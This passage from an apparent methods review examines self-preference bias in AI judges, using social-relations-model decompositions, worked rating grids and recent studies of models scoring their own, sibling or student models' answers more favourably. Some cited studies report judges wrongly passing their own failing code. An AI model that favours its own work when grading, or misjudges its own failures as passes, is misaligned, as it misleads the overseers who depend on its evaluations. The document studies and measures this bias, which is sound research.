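*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the contestants' own consensus to correct their ratings. Ten models judge one another's answers in pairs, and each judge's verdicts produce Elo ratings, the kind used to rank chess players. A small neural network then adjusts how much each verdict counts so that every judge's ratings move toward the average of all ten. On 100 new questions, this raised the average correlation with human rankings from 0.65 to 0.81.

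The method needs no human labels, and it can limit the effect of a judge's unusual preferences. The improvement is measured against the average single judge, so some of it probably comes simply from combining ten opinions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method would reinforce a bias shared by most judges and may make an unusually accurate judge less accurate. A model that correctly rates itself higher than the consensus does would lose that advantage.

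### Wrong answers to hard questions

Even a perfect answer key leaves another confound. A judge that prefers its own wrong answer may be favoring its own work, or it may be unable to tell which answer is correct. The second explanation is plausible because the judge has already answered these questions incorrectly.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, control for this by swapping the answer:

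1. Find a question that the judge answered wrongly and a reference model answered correctly. (For open-ended tasks, the judge's answer only has to be the worse one.)
2. Measure the probability that the judge votes for its own answer over the reference.
3. Replace the judge's answer with a wrong answer to the same question by a third model, and measure the judge's vote again.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first.

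If the judge votes for both wrong answers equally often, its vote does not depend on having written one of them. The table gives some of the results, which vary widely:

| Judge and task | Votes for its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, multiple choice | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Gemma 2 9B, general instructions | 43.5% | 22.9 points |
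| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

Over 37,448 comparisons, votes for other models' worse answers accounted for 89.6 percent of the harmful self-preference that the earlier methods would have reported. The remaining 10.4 percent was specific to the judge's own answers. About half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant.

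Much of the 89.6 percent comes from moving the zero point. A judge that tossed a coin would vote for its own wrong answer half the time, and the earlier measure would count all of those votes as harmful self-preference. With the swap, that judge scores zero. The figure does not cover votes that a model casts for its own better answers, and it does not mean that nine in ten models are unbiased.

The excess is still substantial for some large models, at about 20 points, although the mathematics figure for Qwen2.5-72B is based on only 20 questions. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference, but with the control the benefit was inconsistent, and for Qwen models self-preference tended to grow.

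The control needs a third model that also answered the question wrongly, but the two wrong answers may not be equally bad. A judge could prefer its own wrong answer on merit if that answer contains a small slip and the other is nonsense. Roytburg and colleagues got similar but less precise results when they used only third-model answers with the same mistake as the judge's, so this is less of a concern for questions with a definite answer.

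For translations, summaries and general instructions, other AI models label which answer is worse. If those models share a bias, they can label a good answer as the worse one, and a judge that wrote that answer and rightly prefers it will seem to favor itself.

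## Measuring how far a model favors its own output

Answer keys and outside judges can show whether a model is right to prefer its own work, but many grids have neither. The ratings alone can still answer the narrower question of whether a model scores its own output higher than we would predict from its general leniency and how highly the other judges rate it.

The classic social relations model can't answer this, because it leaves the self cells out. Kwan, John and colleagues (2004), a group that included Kenny, added them by treating a self-rating as a rating in which the perceiver and the target happen to be the same person. With the average and the two effects taken only from cells off the diagonal, the self term is

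$$s_i = y_{ii} - m - a_i - b_i$$

### Two older measures

The two older definitions of self-enhancement both start from a person's self-rating. The social-comparison measure, based on a 1954 theory by Leon Festinger, subtracts the ratings the person gives others. The self-insight measure, based on Gordon Allport's 1937 work, subtracts the ratings the person receives from others.

The social-comparison and self-insight measures can contradict each other. *Self as the Target and the Perceiver* (Kwan, Diaz and colleagues, 2011) describes a hypothetical student, Avani, who auditions for a singing group with three friends. Afterward she says that she was bad and her friends were much worse, but the judges give her 10 out of 10. She thinks too highly of herself by the social-comparison measure, but not highly enough by the self-insight measure.

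Let $R_i$ be the average score that model $i$ gives the others and $C_i$ the average score it receives from them. Putting the self term into the two measures gives

$$y_{ii} - R_i = s_i + \frac{n}{n-1}b_i, \qquad y_{ii} - C_i = s_i + \frac{n}{n-1}a_i$$

The social-comparison measure therefore mixes self-favoritism with the target effect, which stands in for quality. The self-insight measure mixes self-favoritism with the judge's leniency. The multiplier is 1.33 for four models and 1.14 for eight. It is above 1 because a strong author's row contains only its rivals, which are weaker on average than the whole group, and a lenient judge's column contains only scores from the other judges, which are harsher on average.

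### Four models, two of which favor themselves

In this constructed grid, the rows are judges, the columns are authors and the self cells are in bold:

| Judge | A | B | C | D | Average given to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **7** | 8 | 7 | 6 | 7.00 |
| B | 6 | **7** | 6 | 5 | 5.67 |
| C | 5 | 6 | **6** | 4 | 5.00 |
| D | 6 | 7 | 6 | **6** | 6.33 |
| **Average received from others** | 5.67 | 7.00 | 6.33 | 5.00 | **6.00** |

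For model A, the corrected formula gives a perceiver effect of 9/8 × 7 + 3/8 × 5.67 − 3/2 × 6 = 1. Swapping the two averages gives a target effect of 0. A should therefore give itself 6 + 1 + 0 = 7, which it does. The same steps for the other models give:

| Model | Perceiver effect | Target effect | Social-comparison measure | Self-insight measure | Self term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 0 |
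| B | 0 | 1 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −1 | 0 | 1 | −0.33 | 1 |
| D | 0 | −1 | −0.33 | 1 | 1 |

Only C and D favor themselves, by one point each. The social-comparison measure ranks B highest for self-favoring because B's work is better than the work it judges. It makes D look slightly modest because D's extra point doesn't quite make up for the weakness of its work. The self-insight measure ranks A highest because A scores everyone generously. It makes C look modest because C scores harshly, and its extra point only brings its own score close to what the others give it.

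All three measures average 0.5 across the four models. Their averages are equal in any complete grid, because the perceiver effects add up to zero and so do the target effects. Subtracting the average of the other cells from the average of the self cells is therefore enough to show whether the models in a group favor their own output on average, but the decomposition matters for finding out which models do.

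It makes a large difference in the grid of spacecraft plans. Del Campo and colleagues used the self-insight measure, and the other two columns follow from the scores they published:

| Model | Social-comparison measure | Self-insight measure | Self term |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −1.92 | −5.48 | −1.3 |
| o3 | 0.14 | −3.96 | −2.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.39 | −0.17 | −1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −4.98 | 2.44 | −2.2 |

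The models' published self-insight values span almost 8 points, but their self terms lie within 1 point of each other, so nearly all the variation in self-insight comes from differences in harshness. Gemini 2.5 Pro's value was only −0.17 because it marked its own drafts down by about 1.5 points and its leniency happened to add back about 1.4. Del Campo and colleagues took that value as a sign of objectivity and a reason to make the model their main judge.

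Confounding of this kind has also misled researchers who study people. In *Conceptualizing and Assessing Self-Enhancement Bias*, Kwan, John and colleagues (2008) found that people who scored high on the social-comparison measure seemed better adjusted psychologically, but the link disappeared once the researchers controlled for the target effect.

### Whether a judge is as harsh on itself

The self term assumes that a judge applies all of its usual leniency to its own work and gives itself full credit for the quality that others see. Kenny recommends estimating both weights instead:

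$$y_{ii} = m + k\,a_i + q\,b_i + s_i$$

In a 2010 meta-analysis of 24 studies with 2,992 participants, Kenny and Tessa West found that $k$ averaged 0.79 and $q$ averaged 0.64. People's self-ratings therefore reflect their general leniency and their reputation less than their ratings of others do.

With those weights, the self terms in the constructed grid would be 0.21, 0.36, 0.79 and 0.64 instead of 0, 0, 1 and 1. C and D would still have the higher self terms, but by a smaller margin. If AI judges resemble people in this respect, subtracting the full effects understates how far strong authors and lenient judges favor their own output.

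AI judges may not resemble people, because a judge that reads unsigned text has no obvious reason to relax its standards for its own work. $k$ could therefore be close to 1. The other weight could still be low for judges that keep all their scores in a narrow range, since they would score any strong author, including themselves, too low. Estimating the weights requires regressing self-ratings on the two effects across many models, and the four or eight models in a typical grid are too few.

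### Why rankings remove harshness

If every judge ranks the same outputs without ties, no judge can be lenient, because each must give out exactly one first place, one second place and so on. Kwan and colleagues found in 2008 that the self-insight measure is equivalent to the self term when judges use rankings.

The equivalence follows from the formulas above. Count ranks so that a higher number is better. A judge that moves its own output up must move others down, which gives it a slightly low perceiver effect: $a_i = -(s_i - \bar s)/n$, where $\bar s$ is the average self term. Substituting this into the self-insight measure gives

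$$y_{ii} - C_i = \frac{(n-2)\,s_i + \bar s}{n-1}$$

The measure is then just a rescaled self term. It puts the models in the same order and has the same average.

Kwan and colleagues also report that rankings have limitations for assessing self-enhancement. With AI judges, for example, a rank doesn't show how large the gap to the next output is, and a model that others already rank near the top has little room to rank itself higher.

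### Eight models answering medical questions

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions that American physicians had submitted to OpenEvidence, a medical search service. The same eight models then judged the answers. For each question, each judge saw all eight answers in random order and without the models' names, scored each answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, and then ranked them from best to worst. The ranking did not have to follow the scores.

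The study reports three measures, which correspond closely to the ones above:

- **Own-Answer Win Rate** is the share of rival answers that a judge ranks below its own. Like the social-comparison measure, it compares a model's own work with the work of others, so it rises with quality.
- **Answer Score Bias** is a judge's score for its own answer minus the average score from the other seven judges. This is the self-insight measure, so it rises with leniency.
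- **Answer Rank Bias** is the same comparison using ranks, which makes it nearly equivalent to the self term.

On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges ranked the same answers, with a 95 percent interval from 1.18 to 1.26. The published win rates and mean ranks also make it possible to recover the approximate ranks behind the results:

| Model | Rank from other judges | Rank from itself | Answer Rank Bias | Answer Score Bias | Own-Answer Win Rate |
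|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.94 | 0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6 | 1.4 | 2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.24 | 0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

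GPT-5.6 Terra appears to favor its own answers the least of the eight models by score but the second most by rank, probably because it is a harsh judge. The published averages imply that Terra gave its own answers about 3.7 out of 5, while the other judges gave them about 4.4. But Terra also ranked its own answers above 93.7 percent of the competing answers, so it presumably gave most of those less than 3.7, compared with an average of 4.0 across all judges and answers.

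With eight models, Answer Score Bias equals the self term plus 8/7 of the perceiver effect. If Terra did not mark itself down relative to its usual standards, it must have scored other models' answers at least 0.66 points lower than an average judge would. Alternatively, its rankings may not have matched its scores, which the instructions allowed.

A model's win rate in its own rankings reflects the quality of its answers as well as any bias toward them. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4 percent of their rivals, but the other judges also ranked them first more often than any other model's. The two Qwen models seldom ranked their own answers above a rival's, so their win rates alone would suggest that they were unbiased or even biased against their own answers.

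Answer Rank Bias is hard to interpret at both ends of the table. The other judges ranked Opus at about 2.0 on average, so its bias could not have exceeded about 1.0, and it reached 0.97. Because Opus had almost no room to show a larger bias, it is poor evidence for the pattern Ansari and colleagues see in the results. They note that Opus wrote the best answers but had only the fourth-largest bias, and they take this as a sign that self-preference depends on the judge and not on the quality of its answers.

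The Qwen results may reflect less accurate ranking rather than favoritism. A judge that ranked answers at random would place its own at 4.5 on average. If the other judges placed those answers at 7.0, it would have an Answer Rank Bias of 2.5 without any favoritism. A judge only somewhat less accurate than the others could easily produce the 0.32 and 0.73 of the two Qwen models. This can't explain the results for Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash or Opus, since random ranking would have pushed their answers down. It also can't explain Sol's bias, the largest, because the other judges already placed Sol's answers near the middle.

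The researchers calculated the narrow interval around 1.22 across questions for these eight judges, so it reflects uncertainty from the choice of questions. Treating the eight as a sample of judges in general would give an interval of roughly 0.5 to 2.0.

### Checks on the medical result

The full study contains 13,760 judgments, of which 4,960 produced the results above. Ansari and colleagues used another 800 to test whether the scoring criteria caused the bias. On 100 of the questions, the judges ranked the answers by overall quality without seeing any criteria, and the average bias was 1.26 places. The researchers also adjusted for each answer's position, which made no difference.

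The medical specialty of the question mattered little. The bias ranged from 0.91 places in radiology to 1.54 in family medicine, differences that could easily arise by chance. Answers twice as long ranked about 1.3 places better. If all judges favor long answers equally, the effect cancels out of Answer Rank Bias, but a judge that writes long answers and favors them more than the other judges do would still appear to favor itself.

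Another 6,400 judgments came from simulated consultations. Each model played the physician in 200 scenarios from medical teaching, and a model from outside the group, Mistral Small 3.1, played the patient. The judges ranked the conversations after two, four, six and eight turns. The bias averaged between 0.53 and 0.62 places, about half that for the written answers, and did not clearly depend on conversation length.

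A model's win rate for itself can change a lot for reasons unrelated to bias. Qwen 3.5 122B's consultations ranked first among the eight models after two turns and last after eight, and its win rate for itself fell from 72.6 to 29.9 percent. Its Answer Rank Bias changed much less, from 0.62 to 0.41. Claude Opus 5's win rate for itself rose from 51.6 to 88.4 percent as its consultations improved, even though it scored its own work lower than the other judges did at every consultation length.

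The grid contained two models from each of four developers, so Ansari and colleagues also tested whether judges favored answers from their own developer's models. Judges ranked these answers an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other developers did. The researchers say this average can't separate a judge's favoritism toward the other model from its favoritism toward itself, because it includes each model's rating of itself.

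Combining it with the 1.22 gives a rough separation. Suppose that, compared with judges from other families, a model ranks its own answer $x$ places higher and its sibling ranks that answer $y$ places higher. If the family average weights the two equally, then

$$\frac{x+y}{2} = 1.27, \qquad x - \frac{y}{7} = 1.22$$

The second equation subtracts $y/7$ because the sibling is one of the seven other judges. The solution is about 1.4 places for the model itself and 1.2 for its sibling. Most of the apparent self-favoritism may therefore be a taste the two models share.

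The study does not establish whether the judges were right to rank their own answers higher, because the physicians' blind review was still incomplete. Each model answered each question only once, and each judge ranked each set of answers only once, so the results don't show how much the bias would vary from run to run.

### Ten judges and a task without prose

A model might favor its own text because of its style. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed the effect of style by having models choose sentences from a list instead of writing their own. Each of ten models was given 200 ready-made sentences describing events, characters, settings or styles, and picked the 20 that would be most useful for writing a story. Each model did this 30 times, making 300 selections in all. The ten models then rated every selection three times,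 without being told which model had made it, on its originality, coherence, depth and value as a story, using a scale from 1 to 7.

Even without prose, a simple classifier could tell which model had made a selection 50.7 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by chance. A judge could therefore still favor its own selections.

The raw differences between judges' scores for their own selections and for others' ranged from +1.09 for Kimi K2.6 to −0.90 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is the social-comparison measure, so quality affects it, and nearly all the judges rated Kimi's selections highly. To allow for this, Chae and colleagues fitted a mixed model, which combines fixed effects with random ones:

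$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_S \cdot \text{self} + \text{judge} + \text{selector} + \text{selection} + \text{error}$$

The variable "self" is 1 when the judge made the selection and 0 otherwise. The judge term does the work of the perceiver effect, and the selector term (for the model that made the selection) does the work of the target effect. The selection term accounts for differences between the 30 selections by the same model. The coefficient $\beta_S$ is a single self term for all ten judges. The main results for the average of the four ratings were:

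| Analysis | Self effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ten judges, same self effect for all | 0.181 | 0.13 to 0.23 |
| Without the two least discerning judges | 0.003 | −0.05 to 0.06 |
| Ten judges, self effect varies by judge | 0.181 | −0.08 to 0.44 |

With all ten judges included, controlling for quality and severity doesn't reduce the average apparent self-preference, although Chae and colleagues conclude that these controls make it disappear. The ten raw differences average 0.18, the same as the controlled estimate, because quality and severity cancel out of the average in a complete grid. The effect vanishes only when the researchers drop two judges, and it loses statistical significance when they let it vary between judges.

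The two dropped judges were Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, each of which gave one of two neighboring scores in at least 81 percent of its ratings. Both scored their own selections about the same as everyone else's. Dropping them could remove the average effect only if the other judges rated these two models' selections well below average. In that case, both would have a large positive self term, probably of at least 0.7 points. The small Qwen model on MT-Bench had the same problem.

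The average self-favoritism among these ten judges is 0.18 if a failure to tell good work from bad counts as self-favoritism, and about zero if it doesn't.

The third analysis is more informative about judges in general. In it, the estimated standard deviation of self effects across judges is 0.41, more than twice the average effect. If the effects are normally distributed, about a third of judges mark their own selections down. The narrow interval in the first analysis applies to these ten judges if they share one self effect, while the wider interval allows for another ten behaving differently.

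### Comparing answers of equal quality

Another way to control for quality is to compare only answers that are about equally good. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models answer 100 everyday requests. Two outside models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the answers from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated answers within 0.25 points of each other as equally good.

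Each of the 20 models then compared its own answer with an equally good one by another model, once in each order. The researchers counted how often the model chose its own answer both times, then subtracted how often it chose a designated answer both times when two other models had written the pair. This baseline accounts for judges whose choices depend on the order of the answers.

LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, consistently chose its own answer in 74 percent of comparisons, against a baseline of 43 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19 percent, against a baseline of 42 percent. Of the 20 models, eight favored themselves, nine favored others, and three had differences close to zero.

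A judge that chooses by position can have a difference near zero without being fair. Llama 3.2 3B had a baseline of 0.7 percent. The baseline is half the rate at which a judge sticks to its choice, because either answer in a pair can be the designated one. This model therefore stuck to its choice in only about 1.4 percent of pairs. It almost always chose by position, so it had hardly any opportunity to show a preference.

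The negative results also depend on the two outside models. If those models overrated Claude's answers, they would have paired them with better answers by other models, and Claude would have been right to prefer the other models' answers. In a check on hard cases, human experts agreed with the method 79.8 percent of the time about which pairs were equal.

### What the word "own" does

None of these measurements involve telling the judge which work is its own. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told the judges whose work they were reading, sometimes falsely. For each judge, they found 40 pairs of selections, one its own and one by another model, that the judge had rated almost equally in the blind test. The judge then rated each selection separately, three times with a note calling it "your own selection" and three times with a note attributing it to "another language model".

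Judges scored work an average of 0.43 points higher on the 7-point scale when it was labeled as their own than when it had the other label. The true source made almost no difference (0.02 points), and the label had about the same effect on a judge's own selections as on those of others. The experiment was very unlikely to find an effect of the true source because the researchers had chosen pairs that the judge already rated equally. It therefore provides no evidence about blind self-favoritism, but it does isolate the effect of the label.

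All ten judges gave higher scores to work labeled as their own than to work labeled as another model's. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored work labeled as its own 0.44 points higher than in the blind test and hardly changed its scores for work labeled as another model's. GPT-5.5 did not raise its scores for work labeled as its own, but scored work labeled as another model's 0.34 points lower than in the blind test. On average, about two thirds of the gap came from lower scores for "another language model" and one third from higher scores for "your own selection". Some of the drop for "another language model" may be a penalty for work by any language model. A third label naming a human author could have tested this.

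The effect also appeared with full texts. Chae and colleagues had the ten models write 90 research proposals and used another model to even out the proposals' style. Proposals labeled "own" scored about 0.2 points higher overall on a 10-point scale and 0.24 points higher for novelty, but 0.12 points lower for feasibility.

In the medical study, however, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places, when Ansari and colleagues showed judges the real name of the model behind every answer to 200 questions. A judge may not recognize a product name as its own, whereas the label "your own selection" is explicit. The judges in the medical study also saw all eight answers together and had to rank them, while those in the label experiment rated one selection at a time and could raise its score without lowering another's.

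Hiding names therefore does little to reduce self-favoritism in blind grids, since most of the bias appeared without them. The label matters more when a system tells a model to review its own earlier work, as in methods where a model drafts, criticizes and revises an answer.

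## Favoritism between particular pairs of models

In the medical grid, a model's sibling seemed to favor that model's answers almost as much as the model itself did. Self-favoritism may therefore be one case of a broader tendency of judges to favor or disfavor the work of particular models. In the social relations model, this tendency is part of the relationship effect.

A relationship effect can have several causes. Suppose Claude Opus scores an answer by Claude Haiku one point higher than Opus's leniency and Haiku's standing predict. Anthropic built both models and probably trained them on much of the same data, so they may share false beliefs that lead Opus to overlook Haiku's mistakes. They may also write alike, and Opus may prefer that style. Or the extra point may be noise, which only repeated ratings can rule out. The relationship effect is the same number in every case, so a researcher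 who suspects a particular cause has to add a term for it to the statistical model.

### A term for a shared developer

With separate terms for the judge's own work and for work by its siblings, the equation becomes

$$y_{ij} = m + a_i + b_j + \gamma S_{ij} + \lambda F_{ij} + r_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

$S_{ij}$ is 1 when a judge rates its own output, and $F_{ij}$ is 1 when the judge and author are different models from the same developer. Each is 0 otherwise. The coefficient $\gamma$ is how much higher a judge rates its own output than it would rate that of an equally regarded model from another developer. The coefficient $\lambda$, the family effect, is the same difference for other models from the judge's own developer.

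The grid of spacecraft plans has two models from OpenAI and two from Google, so both coefficients can be worked out by hand. GPT-5 and o3 scored each other's drafts 1.06 and 0.79 points below the usual prediction. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro scored each other's 0.89 and 0.96 points below it. These four relationship effects average −0.93. A judge's relationship effects add up to zero, so those toward the other developer's models average +0.46. The family effect is the difference between these averages, about −1.4 points out of 26. The self effect, calculated the same way, is about −2.3. The judges marked down their own drafts most, and drafts by the same developer's other model somewhat less. With ten drafts per model this may be chance, but the scores show no sign of family favoritism.

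If every developer has only one model in the grid, $F_{ij}$ is 0 in every cell and $\lambda$ can't be estimated. A judge that gives higher scores to its developer's house style will score itself highly, and $\gamma$ will include that entire effect. Estimating $\lambda$ requires a second model from the same developer, and adding more questions doesn't help.

Families of unequal size cause a different problem. Suppose five models are equally good, but three come from one developer and each of those three gives its two siblings an extra point. Without a family term, the usual formulas give each sibling a target effect of +0.27 and each of the other two models −0.40, so favoritism alone puts the siblings two thirds of a point ahead.

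### Nine judges and a human anchor

Spiliopoulou and colleagues estimated self and family effects together, with human ratings as the measure of quality. Nine models from four developers answered 596 prompts, mostly questions and summarization tasks, and then scored all 5,364 answers on up to six qualities such as helpfulness and faithfulness. Three trained people also rated each answer. In notation close to that above, with $h$ as the average human score for the answer, the regression is

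$$y = \alpha + \delta_i + \beta_i h + \gamma_i S_{ij} + \lambda_f F_{ij} + \eta_d + e$$

Here $\delta_i$ accounts for the judge's leniency and $\beta_i$ for how strongly its scores follow human scores, so a judge that uses a narrow range of scores doesn't automatically seem to favor itself. The term $\eta_d$ accounts for differences between the six qualities. Each judge has its own self effect $\gamma_i$, and all judges from developer $f$ share one family effect $\lambda_f$.

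| Judge | Self effect | Family effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Positive | Positive |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Positive | Positive |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude v2 | Close to zero | Positive |
| Llama 3 8B | Negative | None found |
| Llama 3 70B, Mistral Large, Mistral 7B | Small | None found |

The effects were small, but so were the differences between models. Most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1, and the typical self effect was about as large as the 0.02-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The two older Claude models are the most informative cases because they favored other Claude models but not themselves.

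Errors in the human scores could produce part of this pattern. Agreement among the three raters averaged only 0.28 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, though they gave identical scores 81 percent of the time. When the quality measure is noisy, a regression underestimates how strongly judges' scores depend on quality. It then predicts scores that are too low for the best models and too high for the weakest, which looks like self-favoritism in strong judges and the opposite in weak ones. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B fit that description, but GPT-3.5 Turbo doesn't, because it is an older model with a positive self effect.

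The regression also has no target effect. If all nine judges liked GPT-4o's style more than people did, the regression would count GPT-4o's share of that preference as self-favoritism. In a second analysis, which partly addresses this concern, Spiliopoulou and colleagues removed one developer's models from the data and used those models' scores in place of the human ones, then did the same for each other developer. The results were similar, so a taste common to all AI judges is probably not the main explanation. Controlling for answer length changed almost nothing.

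### One judge out of three

In the translation benchmark *M-GATE*, a model translates an English sentence into another language and back, and three small models score from 1 to 5 how much of the meaning survived. Most items have no human score, so the researchers compared each judge with the other two by subtracting their average score from its own for every translation. They then compared these differences for translations by models from the judge's own developer and by models from other developers.

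| Judge | Raw gap in favor of its developer | Gap after comparison with the other judges | Excess for its own exact model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.355 | 0.027 | 0.031 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.284 | 0.007 | 0.022 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.181 | −0.001 | 0.036 |

Nearly all of the raw gap disappears, because the three developers' models really do translate well. What remains is mainly in the Google judge. The last column covers only the harder sentences, and it suggests that GPT-5.4 Mini gave itself a little extra without extending the favor to its siblings. All of these amounts are tiny on a five-point scale. (The pooled family effect that *M-GATE* reports for the harder sentences, 0.034, is higher than any single judge's, so it probably mixes in something else, such as differences in leniency.)

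Comparing a judge with other judges is misleading if the others have favorites too. If the OpenAI judge overrates OpenAI's models, the Google judge will look harsh toward them, and its scores for Google's models will look generous by contrast. *CompanionBench* (2026), a test of emotional companionship, avoids this by comparing a judge's treatment of its own developer's models with its treatment of models unrelated to any of the three judges. Even with its own answers left out, GPT-5.1 still favored other OpenAI models by 0.169 points in English and 0.263 in Chinese.

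Many evaluations are too small for such a test. In *IndoNutriQA* (2026), an Indonesian benchmark on clinical nutrition, GPT-4o-mini was 0.186 points more lenient than Claude Haiku 4.5 toward models from developers other than OpenAI, and this gap was 0.125 points larger for OpenAI's models. Only four of the models came from OpenAI, and an increase that large would often arise by chance (p = 0.34). *IndoNutriQA* rightly reports this as a failure to detect an effect rather than as evidence that none exists.

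Shared developers also miss some of the favoritism. Han and Kim compared judges' choices with those of human voters and found that Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash-Lite favored their own developer's models, while Claude Haiku disfavored them. GPT-6 Luna showed no preference for OpenAI's models but a strong one for Anthropic's. A same-developer term would record nothing unusual about Luna. (All the judges rated models from Mistral and Alibaba lower than voters did. Because the judges share that tendency, it would appear in the target effects.)

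### Similar mistakes

A judge can be lenient toward related models simply because it shares their blind spots. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models judge whether programs by the same 12 models would pass particular tests. Running the programs gave the correct answers. For each judge, the researchers calculated how often it wrongly passed a program on tests the program had failed, then divided that rate by the rate for unrelated models' programs.

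Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly passed its own failures 1.71 times as often as unrelated models' failures, and its sibling's 1.70 times as often. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ratios were 1.78 and 1.62. GPT-5's ratios were 20.2 for itself and 11.9 for its relative GPT-oss-120B, but they compare very low error rates, because 97 percent of its verdicts were correct. GPT-oss-120B's ratios were 9.0 for GPT-5 and 6.0 for itself. Gemma 3 27B hardly favored any model.

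Strong models also make subtler mistakes, which any judge is more likely to miss. To allow for this, Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with one similarly capable model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. GPT-5 still marked its own failures as passes about five times as often as Claude Sonnet's. Better work can't explain the gap, because both models' answers were known to have failed the same tests, but the comparison doesn't show whether GPT-5 favored its own code or misread the problem in the same way when writing the code and when judging it.

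Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this kind of overlap directly. Their similarity measure compares how often two models agree on multiple-choice questions with how often independent models of the same accuracy would:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the two models pick the same option, averaged over questions. Expected agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often they would agree by chance if each were right at its usual rate and spread its errors evenly over the wrong options. For example, two models that are each right 80 percent of the time on five-option questions would by chance both be right 64 percent of the time and share a wrong answer 1 percent of the time. Their expected agreement is therefore 65 percent. If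 they agree on 79 percent, $\kappa$ is (0.79 − 0.65)/0.35, or 0.4.

Nine judges then marked free-text answers by 39 models to difficult exam questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67 percent of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51 percent against 41). Across all the models, a model's similarity to the judge correlated with the marks that judge gave it, at 0.84 on average. Much of this correlation reflects accuracy, since capable models resemble capable judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, and within the Qwen and Llama families they were lower for the larger judges.

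A judge that makes the same error as the model it is grading is unlikely to mark the answer wrong, so this result could arise without any preference for familiar writing. The regression also has no term for model family, so it doesn't show how much of the similarity effect comes from models in the same family. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. As this trend continues, errors that once produced favoritism between particular pairs could become errors that every judge shares, which would then be counted as quality in a round-robin grid.

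### Models that learned from the judge

Developers often train new models on text that an existing model wrote, so a judge can have relatives outside its developer's family. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, created such relatives on purpose:

1. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts.
2. The researchers trained three copies of a student model, Mistral 7B, each on one teacher's answers. They did the same with Qwen 2.5 14B.
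3. The students answered two standard sets of questions, and the teachers compared the students' answers in pairs.

Let $p$ be the share of comparisons in which teacher A picks its own student over teacher B's, and $q$ the share in which teacher B picks A's student. Ignoring ties, the preference leakage score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{p-q}{p+q} + \frac{p-q}{2-p-q}\right]$$

If the students are evenly matched, a score of 23.6 percent means that A's student wins 62 percent of the time when its own teacher judges and 38 percent when the other teacher does. With Mistral students, the score was 23.6 percent for the pair GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4 percent for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was nearly the same with Qwen students. The score depends only on how much the two teachers disagree, so it can't show which of them is biased. A fair GPT-4o and a strongly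 biased Gemini could produce the same score as two moderately biased judges.

Using the GPT-4o and Gemini students, Li and colleagues then varied how closely the judge was related to the source of the training data:

| Relation between judge and source of the training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Source had itself learned from the judge, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Source had itself learned from the judge, same prompts | 19.3% |
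| Same family, same series (GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series (GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

The effect was almost as strong after two steps of inheritance, but much weaker for an older model that shared only the brand name. A same-developer term is therefore a crude proxy for lineage. It counts GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo as equally close to GPT-4o, and it misses the link between GPT-4o and a Mistral model trained on its answers.

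This is much stronger evidence about causes than any regression on finished models. The students started out identical and saw the same prompts, so the teachers' answers must have caused the difference in how the judges treated the students. The score also rose with the share of the training data that came from the teacher, and it fell to 5.2 percent when the students learned from the teachers' choices between pairs of answers instead of from their text.

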